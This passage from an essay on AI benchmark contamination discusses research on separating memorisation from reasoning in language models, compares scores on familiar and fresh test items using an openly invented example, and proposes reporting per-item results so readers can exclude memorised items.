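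Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a 7-billion-parameter model. They reasoned that the model uses general skills for many texts but each memorised passage for only one text, so they deleted the parts of its weights that mattered least to its predictions on average. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

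| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit removed almost all recitation and left logical reasoning nearly intact. Arithmetic suffered less than recitation but more than logical reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised many sums or does arithmetic with specialised parts of the network that the edit damaged.

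*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that recall can depend on reasoning in much smaller networks. One network was trained on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. It first learned to add, and gave the correct sums even for the problems whose training answers were wrong. It memorised the wrong answers only later, and even then its middle layers often computed the correct sum. In a second task, about relationships between people, removing an intermediate step of the reasoning also made the network worse at recalling memorised wrong answers.

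So there is probably no clear boundary inside a model, but testers don't need one. They can ask, as in the multiplication example, whether the stored material helps with new problems or only with one item and its close equivalents. How to treat borderline cases such as the MuSR puzzles depends on how broad an ability the score should represent.

### Reporting two figures

A tester can serve both purposes by reporting one score on familiar items and another on fresh items of the same difficulty. School exams provide a precedent. Researchers used to look for inflated exam results by comparing them with a separate test with no consequences for anyone, but pupils may not try as hard on such a test. Koretz and Béguin proposed mixing less predictable "audit items" into the exam itself. One test-preparation book told pupils to expect right-angled triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13.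 An audit item could use a triangle with short sides of 4 and 7, which requires Pythagoras' theorem. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, all in mathematics, in which the audit items often worked as intended.

In this invented example, two AI models answer 1,000 familiar and 1,000 fresh items. The last column shows the share of items recalled, calculated with the earlier formula, (s − a)/(1 − a).

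| Model | Familiar items | Fresh items | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | Implied share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 70% | 12 | 8 to 16 | 40% |
| B | 76% | 75% | 1 | −3 to 5 | 4% |

Model B is better for new problems. For a user with a mix of tasks, the expected success rates are 70 + 12f percent for A and 75 + f percent for B, where f is the fraction of tasks that are familiar. A is therefore better if more than about 45% of the tasks are familiar. This assumes that the model has learned the user's familiar tasks as well as the benchmark items, which is unlikely if the benchmark is widely available on the web.

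The gap for A suggests recall only if the fresh items are equally hard. A model that has never seen either set can serve as a control. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% and 53%, a gap of about 10 points. *CoEval* attributes the other 16 points to memorisation. With so few questions, that estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, but the memorisation itself is not in doubt because the researchers caused it.

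The gap understates what the model gained from training on the test. The small model's score on the fresh questions also rose, from 53% to 74%, perhaps because it had learned the format. In a two-figure report, those 21 points would count as ability.

A small gap is reassuring but does not rule out memorisation. Model B could have recalled up to about a fifth of the familiar items, since a gap of 5 points is within the margin of error. *GIM* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on public and private items across 47 model configurations, and no model clearly did better on the public items. This makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but practice on similar problems would have raised scores on both sets.

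Averages can also hide differences between items. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes this objection to studies that try to undo contamination and judge success by whether the average score returns to that of a clean model. A model with a 70% chance of solving every item has the same average as one with a 95% chance on half of them and 45% on the rest. The paper recommends estimating the probability of success for each question, which requires asking each one many times.

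Angulo and colleagues also want published results to include more than a single score. They distinguish at least five kinds of contamination, and a private test set deals with only one. In the documents they reviewed, no developer or tester had addressed all five.

Morton and colleagues suggest that network engineers wait about 50 seconds before counting a packet as lost, and record every delay. Someone interested in video calls can later count every packet that took longer than, say, half a second as lost, without repeating the measurement. For each test item, AI testers could likewise publish the result, the item's publication date, and any known copies or near-equivalents in the training data. Readers could then include or exclude familiar items depending on what they want to predict.
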